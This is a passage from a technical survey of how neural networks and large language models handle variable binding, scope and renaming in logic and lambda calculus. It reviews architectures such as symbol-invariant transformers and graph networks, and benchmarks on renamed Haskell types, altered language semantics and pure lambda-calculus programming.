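The same weights process every stream. But a single stream loses information. In the stream for c, the formula looks the same as (a ⊕ a) ∧ c, which can never be true. The network therefore also builds a combined version of the input, which every stream can attend to. At the positions of a, the combined version uses the vector from a's own stream, and likewise for the other names. At all other positions, it averages the vectors from all streams. The output score for the name a comes from a's stream, while the scores for operators and other fixed symbols are averages over all streams.

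Let M be the network and f any one-to-one renaming of the interchangeable names. The theorem states that

M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

for every input x. Renaming the input renames the output in the same way and changes nothing else.

The proof follows the construction. Swapping a and b in the example turns the formula into (b ⊕ a) ∧ c. The new stream for a is the old stream for b and vice versa, so renaming only changes the order of the streams. All streams share their weights, so each goes through the same computation as before. Averaging over the streams gives the same result in any order. The exceptions at the positions of names move along with the names, and so do the output scores. The argument does not depend on training, so it also holds for random weights, and a network that is consistent under renaming can still give wrong answers.

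*Names Don't Matter* compares the design with the earlier methods. In two of the rows below, names in the training data always appeared in a fixed order, and in the other two, the networks had a tenth of the usual data. The numbers are percentages of correct answers on ordinary test formulas with up to five propositions:

| Training data | Ordinary | Shuffled names | Random vectors | Symbol-invariant |
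|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional, fixed order | 41.57 | 93.85 | 93.25 | 98.03 |
| Propositional, tenth of data | 63.26 | 57.48 | 55.23 | 70.43 |
| Temporal, fixed order | 34.13 | 97.96 | 95.94 | 98.24 |
| Temporal, tenth of data | 87.47 | 89.50 | 87.32 | 93.46 |

Within each row, the networks were trained on the same data but differed in size. The symbol-invariant networks used shorter vectors, though in propositional logic they had larger feed-forward layers. An ordinary network did not improve when given the larger layers, so they are unlikely to explain the difference in performance.

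The biggest gains came in propositional logic with unfamiliar names. The symbol-invariant network, trained on five propositions, solved 97.63 per cent of validation formulas with up to ten propositions. An ordinary network trained on ten propositions solved 87.87 per cent. This comparison slightly favours the symbol-invariant network, because the researchers had used ten-proposition validation formulas to choose its arrangement of attention layers. On the harder test with longer formulas, the symbol-invariant network solved 95.05 per cent. Without the combined version of the input, it solved only 72.35 per cent, which fits the example above, since "exclusive or" depends on how two names relate.

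The design cannot always avoid capture when reducing lambda terms, because it cannot output a name that is absent from its input. For example, (λx.λy.x y)(y x) reduces to λz.(y x) z, where the bound variable needs a third name because x and y are both free in the argument. *Names Don't Matter* suggests keeping some spare streams for fresh names.

The other gap concerns scope. The theorem covers only renamings that replace every occurrence of a name with the same new name. λx.λx.x and λx.λy.y are alpha-equivalent, but the first contains one name and the second contains two, so no such renaming turns one into the other. Propositional and temporal logic have no binders, so the problem never came up in the experiments. On lambda terms, the network would still have to learn from examples which binder a variable belongs to.

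### Links from binders to variables

A graph can represent scope directly. In *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2017) start with the tree of a formula, in which each operator has edges to its parts. They add an edge from each quantifier to every occurrence of its variable, merge the occurrences of each variable into one node, and delete its name. Alpha-equivalent formulas then give the same graph, and the graph still determines the formula up to the names of its bound variables. *Improving Graph Neural Network Representations of Logical Formulae with Subgraph Pooling* (2019) likewise merges the occurrences of each variable and gives all variables the same generic name.

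A graph neural network keeps a vector at each node. In every round, each node receives messages computed from its neighbours' vectors and updates its own. Paliwal, Loos and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Representations for Higher-Order Logic and Theorem Proving*, used such a network to guide a proof assistant called HOL Light. The network chose one of 41 kinds of proof step and the lemmas to use in it, having trained on human proofs of about 10,200 theorems. They then counted how many of 3,225 other theorems the system could prove:

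| Network | Theorems proved (%) |
|---|---|
| Earlier network that reads formulas as strings | 32.65 |
| Network that ignores the order of symbols | 37.98 |
| Graph network, no rounds of messages | 40.86 |
| Graph network, 12 rounds | 49.95 |
| Graph network, 12 rounds, all variables named x | 37.36 |

The gap between 32.65 and 49.95 per cent overstates the value of structure, because the string model did worse than a model that ignored word order. The string model was also a convolutional network, not a transformer, so the comparison changes both the architecture and the input. The gain from 40.86 to 49.95 per cent is more informative, because it comes from the rounds of messages, and only these let the network use the edges.

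Paliwal and colleagues encoded binding less carefully than Wang and colleagues. They merged all identical subexpressions, including variables with the same name and type but different binders. In λx.λx.x, both binders connect to a single node for x, and no edge shows which one binds the last x. Yet merging improved their results. The best network without it proved 46.66 per cent of the theorems, though it was trained with smaller batches. Choosing a useful proof step evidently depends on much more than scope.

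More surprisingly, hiding the variable names lowered performance by more than 12 points. Different variables still had different nodes, so the formulas kept their logical meaning. Paliwal and colleagues concluded that names chosen by people contain useful information. A mathematician who writes n or ε usually has a certain kind of quantity in mind, and similar theorems tend to use similar letters. A network that treats all names alike cannot use these hints.

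After 12 rounds of message passing, a node has received information from at most 12 edges away, and Paliwal and colleagues found that some of their formulas were deeper than that. Attention can connect any two nodes in one step, so Kogkalidis, Melkonian and Bernardy (2024) combined it with the tree structure in *Learning Structure-Aware Representations of Dependent Types*. They worked with Agda, a programming language and proof assistant whose types can contain terms and variables.

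Their network, called QUILL, represents a variable by the path from its binder. The construction works as follows:

1. A node's position in the tree is a sequence of left and right turns from the top. The network learns one matrix for "left" and one for "right", both of which preserve the length of vectors, and multiplies them along the path.
2. Combining a variable's matrix with its binder's matrix cancels the part of the path that they share. What remains describes the route from the binder to the variable.
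3. The network applies this remaining matrix to a single learned vector, and the result represents the variable.

This replaces de Bruijn indices, which Kogkalidis and colleagues consider a poor input because a network still has to count binders to follow them. QUILL receives the result of the count instead. The same matrices also adjust the attention scores, so a score can depend on the path between two nodes.

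The task was to rank the available lemmas by their relevance to a gap in a proof. Kogkalidis and colleagues scored the rankings by average precision, which is the share of relevant lemmas among those ranked at or above each relevant lemma, averaged over all the relevant lemmas. If the relevant ones are in first and fourth place, the score is (1 + 2/4)/2 = 75 per cent. On files from Agda's standard library, QUILL scored 50.2 per cent and a plain transformer 10.9. On TypeTopology, a library written in a very different style, they scored 22.5 and 5.8.

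Both networks trained on the same 481 files, but the plain transformer was an unusually weak baseline. It gave every variable the same vector, so it could not tell variables apart, whereas a normal transformer at least has their names. It also used a simplified form of attention without the softmax. The comparison therefore does not show whether links to binders work better than names. QUILL kept about three quarters of its average precision when only the links were removed and all variables shared one vector, so most of the gap to the plain transformer must come from the tree positions, the form of attention and the way these work together.

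### Repeating one learned step

Once a network has found the right variable, it may need many more steps to compute its value. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, studied this with lists of assignments such as

x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2, x₈₈ = 6, x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂, x₉₁ = x₄₂ + x₈₈, x₁₀₁ = x₂₃ × x₉₁

where all arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The first three values are given, the next two are 22 and 8, and the last is 176, which leaves 15. The network had to find every value. It trained on lists with up to 32 variables and had to solve lists with up to 128.

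Altabaa and colleagues added four things to a transformer. The same block of layers runs repeatedly, with more rounds for longer chains of dependencies. Training requires the network to have the values of given variables ready after the first round, those of variables that depend only on these after the second, and so on. After each round, the network converts every vector into a few definite choices, such as "variable x₂₃, value 22", and makes a new vector from them, which stops small errors from building up. Finally, they corrupted some values during training so that the network would learn to correct mistakes.

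With all four additions, the network solved nearly all lists of every size tested. Without the conversion into definite choices or the practice at repairs, accuracy fell gradually as lists got longer. A transformer that wrote out its calculations as a chain of thought was nearly perfect up to 32 variables, but its accuracy fell quickly beyond about 40. Transformers that answered directly failed on all but small lists.

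All methods were trained on lists from the same size range. Altabaa and colleagues tuned each method and compared the best networks, but did not match the networks for size. They counted an answer as wrong if any value in it was wrong. Under this rule, a network that got each value right 99 per cent of the time, independently, would solve only about 28 per cent of lists with 128 variables. The steep fall for chains of thought could therefore come from a fairly small error rate per step.

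The design specifies much of the algorithm. Training prescribes which values to compute in which round, and the vectors have separate slots for a variable's name and its value. The network still had to learn lookup and arithmetic. Altabaa and colleagues traced the lookup to two attention layers. The first copies the names of the variables on the left of an equation, and the second uses those names to fetch the variables' values. Because the lookup relies on names and relative positions, it works equally well in longer lists.

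This is closer to following variables than to handling scope, because each name receives a value only once, so there is no shadowing. The test problems were larger than those in training, but all 128 names had already occurred in training.

### A reducer made of spiking neurons

At the far end from the plain transformer is a network with no learned rules at all. Lazovskiy, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2026), in *Fully Spiking Neural Implementation of λ-Calculus β-Reduction via Biologically Documented Mechanisms*, built a lambda calculus evaluator from simulated neurons that communicate by brief pulses, called spikes. A neuron adds up incoming spikes, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. The input is a term in prefix notation with de Bruijn indices, and each reduction step has five parts:

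- To find the redex, one neuron looks for an application sign directly followed by a λ. The signal from the first symbol arrives with a delay of one symbol, so both signals reach the neuron together. Together they raise its charge to 1.26, above the threshold of 1, while one alone raises it only to 0.63. A second neuron then blocks further detections, which selects the leftmost redex.
- To find where the function's body ends, another neuron counts variables against application signs, much as attention layers could do to find the end of a scope.
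- To find the variables to replace, the network compares the depth of each variable's binder with the depth of the redex's λ.
- To adjust indices in the argument, a pulse travels around a ring of eight neurons, one place for each unit of the adjustment.
- To copy a symbol, the network strengthens the connections between neurons that fire together, and later uses the strengthened connections to reproduce the pattern.

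Lazovskiy and colleagues designed the circuits and calculated the connection strengths from the responses of single simulated neurons. Only the connections used for copying change while the network runs. This is learning in the neuroscientific sense, but the network learns only the symbol it is currently copying. It has no training set and never learns a rule of the calculus.

The network agreed with the baseline, a conventional normal-order evaluator, on every test. The tests included arithmetic with numbers encoded as lambda terms, such as 2 × 3, and random terms of up to 14 symbols. Most groups of tests had only a few dozen terms or fewer, but this is less of a problem than it would be for a trained network, because an error here would point to a faulty circuit rather than a lack of training data.

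The reducer works only on closed terms, because its encoding can confuse free variables with bound ones. The number of neurons can grow with the square of the term's length, and one step on a 20-symbol term takes about 0.7 seconds of simulated time. Lazovskiy and colleagues state that no symbolic computation takes place outside the simulation, but they sort the copied symbols by their position in the input without describing any neurons that do the sorting.

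The reducer, like the weights that Zhang and colleagues set by hand for deduction, is evidence of what a network can compute, but not of what it learns through training.

### The price of built-in structure

The best argument for building in structure is that it covers untested cases. Shuffling names during training made an ordinary network almost perfectly consistent on familiar temporal logic formulas, but no finite test can show that a network is consistent on every input. The theorem for the symbol-invariant transformer applies to every input. The experiments also show practical benefits, mainly when data are scarce or a problem contains more names than any training problem.

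The benefit can be tiny if training already covers enough names. In temporal logic with a fixed order of names, the symbol-invariant network scored 98.24 per cent and shuffling scored 97.96. Shuffling needs no new architecture but, like random vectors and streams, it requires someone to specify which symbols are interchangeable. This is easy for logical formulas and harder for ordinary programs because, as Işık and colleagues point out, names such as "electricity bill" and "water bill" have their own meanings.

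Each additional stream requires another pass through the network. With ten names, the time per propositional formula rose only from 3.38 to 5.13 milliseconds, but *Names Don't Matter* predicts that the computation will become prohibitive for programs with hundreds of variables. Converting an expression to a graph or tree requires a parser, which needs the expression to be complete, well-formed and in a known notation. A plain transformer can read a half-written term or a proof that mixes formulas with English.

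It can also build on pretraining, which greatly helped Scholak and colleagues' large network on lambda terms. Işık and colleagues' random vectors require training from scratch, but an existing transformer can be converted to use streams, with its vector for one name serving as "this name" and its vector for another as "other name". After one further pass through the training data, a converted network scored 85.91 per cent on the hard temporal logic test, slightly above the 84.13 per cent for the same design trained from scratch. However, the conversion leaves out the combined version of the input, and in propositional logic the converted network scored 70.11 per cent, compared with 95.05 for the full design.

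Built-in structure also makes it harder to tell what transformers learn. A parser that links each variable to its binder has already applied the scope rule, so a network can do well on the resulting graph without learning the rule. With random vectors or streams, the network still has to learn scope, but neither method has yet been tested on a calculus with binders.

*Names Don't Matter* also tested GPT-5.2, a general language model that is now an older one, on the same kinds of formulas after giving it four worked examples. On the hard test, GPT-5.2 solved 99.49 per cent of the propositional formulas, against 95.05 per cent for the symbol-invariant network, but only 81.45 per cent of the temporal formulas, against 90.47 per cent. It averaged 37 seconds per temporal formula. The two models differ greatly in size and training data.

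With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 had an alpha-covariance of 77.56 per cent on temporal formulas with five propositions and 1.03 per cent on propositional ones. The second figure implies about 119 different answers to 120 renamings, which is suspicious because five propositions have only 32 complete assignments of true and false. The count probably treats the same assignment as a new answer when its parts are listed in a different order. A model that always listed names alphabetically would then score close to zero even if it chose the same truth values every time.

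## Large language models on renamed programs and unfamiliar calculi

General language models are trained on large amounts of code. A model may predict that a function called `sort` returns a sorted list because of its name, or it may have memorized a library function. In either case, it can answer questions about the function without following the rules of the language. To measure how much a model depends on familiar names and memorized code, researchers change the names and test it again.

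Consistently renaming a program's bound variables does not change its meaning, so a model that follows the rules should give the same answer up to renaming. If a model solves 90 per cent of a set of tasks with the original names and 50 per cent with new ones, its success on at least 40 per cent of the tasks depended on the names.

A drop in score after renaming can have several causes. The model may have used the names as hints, as Paliwal and colleagues' graph network did when choosing proof steps. It may have recognised the original program and recalled the answer. The new names may also be harder to process, for example because they split into more tokens. A model can also make the same mistake under every renaming, so neither a steady score nor a high alpha-covariance proves that it follows the rules.

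### Type inference without helpful names

System F is a lambda calculus with variables for types as well as for values. The identity function has the type ∀a. a → a, where ∀a binds a, which stands for any type. Haskell's core language is based on System F, but programmers usually leave out the ∀, so each type signature implicitly binds its own type variables.

*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* introduced TF-Bench, a set of 188 functions from Haskell's standard library. A model receives a function's definition and the types of everything the definition uses, and must write the function's type. An answer is correct if it is alpha-equivalent to the true type. Haskell's compiler tests this by checking a small proof that the two types are equal.

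Three rewrite operators remove natural language from the tasks. One turns the names of types, such as Bool, into T1, T2 and so on. Another turns type variables into t1, t2 and so on, and the last turns the names of functions and operators into f1, f2 and so on. This is one task before and after all three:

| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| `not :: Bool -> Bool` | `f3 :: T1 -> T1` |
| `(.) :: (b -> c) -> (a -> b) -> a -> c` | `f4 :: (t1 -> t2) -> (t3 -> t1) -> t3 -> t2` |
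| `span :: (a -> Bool) -> [a] -> ([a], [a])` | `f2 :: (t1 -> T1) -> [t1] -> ([t1], [t1])` |
| `break p = span (not . p)` | ``f1 p = f2 (f3 `f4` p)`` |
| `break :: ?` | `f1 :: ?` |

Here [a] is a list of things of type a, and the dot joins two functions into one. The rewritten task has the following solution:

1. The first function that f4 joins is f3, which has type T1 → T1. On f4's line, t1 and t2 therefore both stand for T1.
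2. The second function, p, must then have type t3 → T1, and so does the joined function.
3. f2 accepts any function that returns a T1, so on f2's line t1 stands for whatever t3 stands for.
4. f1 therefore has type (t3 → T1) → [t3] → ([t3], [t3]).

The `t1` on `f4`'s line and the `t1` on `f2`'s line belong to different binders. A model that treated them as the same variable would conclude that the list contains elements of type `T1` and give too narrow a type. In the original task, this mistake would not affect the answer, because `a` happens to stand for the same type on both lines. The renaming therefore makes the task a better test of scope, probably by accident.

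The researchers tested 64 models. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original names | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.42 | 55.85 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.72 | 53.01 |
| o3 | 81.91 | 52.66 |
| GPT-5 | 83.34 | 51.95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.34 | 47.52 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.62 | 41.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.70 | 51.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.70 | 44.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.79 | 31.38 |

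With 188 tasks, sampling error is about seven points either way for scores near 50 per cent, so the order of the top few models means little. The drop of 29 points or more is far too large to be due to chance. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. The three GPT-5 models scored almost the same with the original names, but without them the larger models outscored the smaller ones, which suggests the original names had concealed a difference in ability.

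How much of the drop comes from variable binding is less clear. The researchers also tested each operator separately on three older models. Renaming types did the most damage, then renaming functions, and renaming type variables had a much smaller effect. Type names such as Bool are constants rather than bound variables, so much of the loss has little to do with binders in the strict sense. In the task above, the definition's only parameter, p, keeps its name. If models often confused type variables from different lines, renaming these variables alone should have hurt performance more.

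Memorisation probably accounts for part of the loss. The functions come from a library that has been public for decades, and many web pages give their types. A model that has memorised the type of `break` can produce it without using the definition, but cannot do so for `f1`. Tests on newly written functions with ordinary names would help separate the effect of memorisation from that of hints in the names, because a model could not have memorised the types of new functions.

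### What reasoning at length adds

Three of the models can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Reasoning raised their scores as follows:

| Model | Original names | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.77 → 90.42 | 46.81 → 55.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.19 → 83.51 | 30.32 → 51.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.49 → 86.70 | 35.64 → 44.15 |

The researchers divide the gain on rewritten tasks by the gain on the originals and call the result reasoning effectiveness. It is 3.41 for Claude, 3.90 for Gemini and 1.37 for Qwen. They interpret a high value as a sign that the model has become better at reasoning about programs, not just at using cues from names.

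But a model that already scores 88 per cent can gain only 12 more points, and the comparison changes when improvement is measured by the share of errors removed. Reasoning removed 22 per cent of Claude's errors with the original names and 17 per cent without them. For Qwen, the figures were 32 and 13 per cent. Only Gemini improved more on the rewritten tasks by this measure, with 24 per cent of errors removed with the original names and 30 per cent without them. Reasoning clearly helped when names were uninformative, but all three models still scored more than 30 points lower than with the original names.

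Further training on code can make a model better at programs with their original names but worse at the same programs renamed. One Qwen2.5 model rose from 74.47 to 82.45 per cent with the original names but fell from 36.17 to 31.91 per cent on the rewritten tasks. The largest DeepSeek-V2 model improved greatly on both. Further training on mathematics improved scores on both versions in all three models tested, usually more on the rewritten one. Qwen2-72B, for example, rose from 63.83 to 71.28 per cent with the original names and from 21.81 to 33.51 per cent on the rewritten tasks. Three models are too few for a general conclusion about training on mathematics.

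### Names with a misleading meaning

A meaningless name gives a model no help, but a familiar name with a new meaning actively points to the wrong answer. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested this by adding a line like the following to Python programs:

`len, print = print, len`

Normally, `len` returns the length of a list and `print` displays its argument. After this line, each name refers to the other's function. This is a form of shadowing, because the program's own definitions hide the built-in ones. Displaying the length of x now requires `len(print(x))`, although `print(len(x))` looks right.

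Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from public code and swapped two built-in names that each function used. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the original function body, which the swap had made wrong, and to the corrected one. Every model gave the wrong body a higher probability every time. In the OPT and early GPT-3 families, this preference was stronger in larger models, although larger models usually do better. Models trained specifically on code showed no such clear trend.

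This way of scoring puts language models at a disadvantage because they are trained to predict what people write. People almost never swap `len` and `print`, and the original functions were on GitHub and may have been in the models' training data. A larger model memorizes more of that code and so assigns it a higher probability. The probabilities therefore do not show whether a model could work out what the program does if asked.

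Chat models took a more direct test. They had to choose the correct program from the two versions, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Two Claude models of the time scored between 10 and 18 per cent, with the larger one ahead, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed below 4 per cent. Scores so far below guessing mean that the familiar names systematically misled the models. GPT-4 still did not reach the correct program after several rounds of hints in conversation.

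### Programs under altered rules

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 newer models a more demanding version of this test. Each model received a program in a small C-like language, together with the language's complete rules, and had to give the final values of all variables. The study used three sets of rules. The first kept the usual meanings. The second swapped common operators, so that + meant subtraction, * meant division and < meant "greater than". The third replaced operators and keywords with symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly occur in training data.

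When the prompt supplies the rules, + again has two definitions, and the one in the prompt should override the one from training, much as an inner binder overrides an outer binder of the same name.

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations. Small-step semantics has a separate rule for each elementary step of a calculation, while K semantics uses fewer, coarser rules. The following are percentages of correct answers on short programs written by people. The columns for usual meanings and new symbols come from the small-step version:

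| Model | Usual meanings | New symbols | Swapped, small-step | Swapped, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 | 41 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77 | 48 | 2 | 3 |

DeepSeek-Qwen got 77 per cent of the programs with new symbols right, but only 3 per cent of those with swapped operators in the same notation. It could therefore often apply rules from the prompt, but the familiar meaning of + interfered when the operators were swapped. Misreading the notation is unlikely to explain the errors, because most models matched individual rules, including the altered ones, to English descriptions almost perfectly.

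Writing out the steps did not help with swapped operators. When Llama worked step by step, its score rose from 25 to 77 per cent under the usual small-step rules but fell from 5 to 2 per cent with swapped operators. Written steps give a transformer more computation, as the theorems about chains of thought suggest, but if it uses the wrong meaning of + at each step, it reaches the wrong answer more reliably.

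Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception to the claim in the paper's title, at least on short programs. Its score barely fell when operators changed meaning, so a language model can follow supplied rules over learned ones. It did much worse on computer-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, even under the usual small-step rules, where it scored 69 per cent. Its score fell to 47 per cent with new symbols and 39 per cent with swapped operators.

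QwQ's scores of 7 and 71 per cent are odd, since the operators have the same new meanings in both notations. The difference may be partly due to how arithmetic is written. The usual small-step rule for addition contains + twice, once as a symbol in the program and once as ordinary mathematical addition, and a reader has to keep the two apart when meanings are swapped. The K rule uses +Int for the mathematical operation, which might make this easier. But o3-mini did better with the small-step notation, so this can't be the whole explanation.

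A stricter task required models to list every rule application and every intermediate state. Only four models got any complete list right. Gemini did best, with 32 per cent under the usual small-step rules and 35 per cent under both altered sets. A single wrong step makes the entire answer wrong, and half of the short programs needed at least 20 steps. If errors were independent, 32 per cent on a 20-step program would correspond to about 94 per cent accuracy per step. Because the altered rules did not lower Gemini's score, the difficulty seems to come from the length of the task.

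### When ignoring the rules costs little

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, used the same language for a task with a much shorter answer. A model has to say whether a program runs without an error and, if not, which rule it violates. They made five faulty versions of each valid program:

- one with a `break` outside a loop
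- one with a `continue` outside a loop
- one that divides by zero
- one that takes a remainder after division by zero
- one that uses an undeclared variable

This study tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On short programs, the median drop in accuracy was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 points with new symbols. The earlier study found the opposite order, with misleading symbols reducing accuracy more than unfamiliar ones, but the design of the task can explain the apparent contradiction.

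Swapping operators mainly affects one of the five faults, division by zero, because * and / trade places while the remainder sign keeps its meaning. In the swapped language, `3045 * 0` is a division by zero and `3045 / 0` is harmless. An undeclared variable, by contrast, is an error whether + means addition or subtraction. A model that applied none of the new rules would therefore miss the division by zero but still get the other five of the six versions right, or about 83 per cent.

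Four models scored 99 per cent under the usual K rules and between 77 and 81 per cent with swapped operators, about what we would expect if they ignored the swap. Marinov and colleagues also report that accuracy on division by zero fell with swapped operators, and that the strong models often classified faulty programs as valid. With new symbols, where a model cannot rely on what it learned in training, the same four models scored 98, 91, 77 and 72 per cent. Swapping lowered accuracy much more in the earlier task because using the wrong meaning of + made nearly every answer wrong.

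A model could therefore score 80 per cent on this task without using the altered rules at all. Thimmaiah and colleagues' test is better evidence, because a model that relies on the usual meanings is very unlikely to pass it.

### Writing programs in the pure lambda calculus

LamBench, by the programmer Victor Taelin, asks models to write lambda terms instead of evaluating them. It has 120 problems in Lamb, a small language that consists of the pure lambda calculus plus names for definitions. There are no built-in numbers or lists, so a program has to encode these as functions. In one standard encoding, a number n is a function that applies f to x n times, and this term adds two numbers:

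λm.λn.λf.λx.m f (n f x)

The addition term for Church numerals applies f to x n times and then m more times. Writing it requires keeping four binders distinct, and exchanging the last f and x would break it. Harder problems require a type checker or a Sudoku solver. The test program reduces the model's term on each test input, and the model gets credit only if every output is correct.

AI Beat, a website, reported these results in April 2026:

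| Model | Problems solved, of 120 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 |

The zeros are poor evidence about the models until someone examines the failed programs, because a fault in how the benchmark ran these models or read their answers would produce the same scores. Nobody seems to have confirmed such a fault. AI Beat suggests instead that the ability appeared suddenly in a new generation of models, which is hard to believe. GPT-5.1 would have to fail at everything, including the addition of two encoded numbers, which is in many textbooks, while GPT-5.2 solved 88 problems. Two companies would also need to have made the same leap from one version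 to the next.

How a model was run mattered in another case. GPT-5.5 at first scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.4. According to a commenter on Hacker News, it moved to the top when Taelin repeated the test through OpenAI's API instead of its coding tool, Codex. Each model also had only one attempt per problem, so a gap of two problems, such as the one between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could easily be chance.

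Still, a model that solves 108 of these problems can write long terms with many binders and nearly always refer to the right ones. Its training data cannot have included many programs in Lamb itself, although the lambda calculus is a standard subject and Taelin had published a tutorial on one of the problems, the fast Fourier transform. Commenters noted that every model failed that problem anyway, and some blamed the terse wording of the task.

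The benchmark does not test capture avoidance, however. The model chooses its own variable names and can make them all different, so neither shadowing nor capture need arise in what it writes. Names may clash during reduction, but the test program handles the substitution. A model could solve all 120 problems and still wrongly reduce (λx.λy.x) y to λy.y when asked to do the reduction itself.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

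Language models also write proofs for Lean, a proof assistant built on a typed lambda calculus. These proofs are terms with binders, and Lean rejects a proof if a name has no binder or refers to the wrong one in a way that breaks the argument. A proof that Lean accepts is therefore correct, however many variables it has, and a long one is good evidence of skill with formal languages.

Such a proof shows what a model can achieve together with a proof checker. The model can submit a draft, read the error messages, and try again as many times as it is allowed. If each attempt had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89 per cent of the time. The final proof looks the same whether the model kept track of every variable from the start or corrected a dozen scoping errors along the way, so it doesn't show what the network computes in a single forward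 pass. Lean also performs the substitutions itself, so a model can write valid proofs without carrying out a capture-avoiding substitution.

The checker tests the proof only against the theorem as the model or a person has stated it, so a scoping error in the statement can go undetected. For example, "there is a number M that is at least as large as f(x) for every x" means that the function f has an upper bound. Swapping the binders gives "for every x there is a number M that is at least as large as f(x)", which is true of any function from numbers to numbers, since M can be f(x) itself. Lean would accept the one-line proof of this second statement.

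## What accuracy, attention maps and probes leave undecided

Many procedures can give the same right answers, so a high test score rules out only those that would have done worse on the same items. Attention maps and probes are the easiest ways to look inside a network, but they rule out fewer of the remaining procedures than one might hope.

### Programs that agree on every test term

A beta-reduction program that follows all six of Selinger's clauses renames binders where necessary to avoid capturing free variables. An otherwise identical program that never renames binders will sometimes capture one. If 0.5 per cent of the terms in a test need renaming, the second program still scores 99.5 per cent. If none do, both score 100 per cent, however large the test is.

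Flach and Lamb deleted every pair that needed renaming, citing Barendregt's convention. But distinct names at the start make only the first step safe. Reducing (λx.x x)(λy.λz.y z) causes a name clash at the last step, and such cases could easily have come up in the full-reduction task, with about 19 steps per term. With those cases deleted, a program that never renames should get every item right in both tasks. A score of 99.73 per cent therefore cannot show whether the network resembles that program or one that renames when necessary.

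Shadowing is a separate matter, since clause 4 involves no renaming. Flach and Lamb give a worked example that shows how much can depend on it. They compute 2 × 3 with encoded numbers, where 3 is λf.λx.f (f (f x)), and along the way they reduce a term of this form inside λa.λb:

(λx.(3 a) ((3 a) x)) b → (3 a) ((3 a) b)

The encoded 3 has its own λx, and clause 4 prevents substitution from replacing the x's bound by it. A program without that clause would turn 3 into λf.λx.f (f (f b)) and return λa.λb.a (a (a b)), giving 3 as the result of 2 × 3. The networks' training data may contain few steps like this, though, because Flach and Lamb made their named terms by assigning letters in order to the variables of nameless terms, which would normally give each binder its own letter.

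The versions with de Bruijn indices are more informative about capture, because an argument that moves under a binder can need its indices adjusted even when no names would clash. For example, λ ((λ λ 2) 1) reduces to λ λ 2, but without the adjustment the result would be λ λ 1. The same term with names, λa.((λx.λy.x) a), needs no renaming, so the deletion would not have removed it. The network's score on just the terms that need the adjustment would be better evidence about capture than any published figure.

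### Unfamiliar letters

One remedy is to test a network on symbols that it never saw in training. Gröndahl and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers use variable binding?*, tried this with BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers pretrained on English text. They reported that both networks could copy and reverse strings after a switch of vocabulary, but failed completely when they only had to classify strings. A month later they withdrew the paper because of an error in their code, so these results should carry no weight. In 2023, Gröndahl and Asokan published new experiments with T5 under the title *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*

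They divided 20 letters into two sets of ten. In the first experiment, T5 trained on one set and took the test on the other. In the second, the letters gave the answer away during training. For instance, all strings with a repeated letter used the first set and all strings without one used the second, and the test switched the sets. In a variant, a tenth of the training examples broke this pattern. These are the percentages of correct answers for the two halves of each task:

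| Task | New letters | Switched letters | Switched, a tenth mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy / reverse a string | 100 / 97 | 75 / 72 | 100 / 99 |
| Recognise a copy / a reversal | 100 / 88 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Palindrome / not a palindrome | 100 / 90 | 7 / 0 | 90 / 91 |
| Repeated letter / no repeated letter | 96 / 100 | 8 / 10 | 30 / 10 |

With new letters, T5 seemed to have learned what a repetition is. When the letters alone predicted the answer, it learned to rely on them instead, and for repetitions it mostly continued to do so even when a tenth of the training examples contradicted this pattern. A model that relies on the letters would still score about 90 per cent on an ordinary test, where the data is mixed in the same way as the training data.

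Gröndahl and Asokan caution that even the success with new letters does not establish that a network learned a symbolic rule, because something else could have produced it. Suppose the vector for one letter is (0, 1) and the vector for another is (1, 0). A network could check whether two letters are the same by comparing their vectors entry by entry. With either letter, this means comparing a 0 with a 0 and a 1 with a 1, so practice on the first letter also covers the second. The network would then recognise repetitions of new letters without having anything like a variable.

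This objection matters less for the lambda calculus than it may seem. The hand-built binding head matches a name with itself by comparing vectors, which is a perfectly good way to carry out that part of the scope rule. Whether this method works for every name and respects the ends of scopes is more important than whether it is called symbolic.

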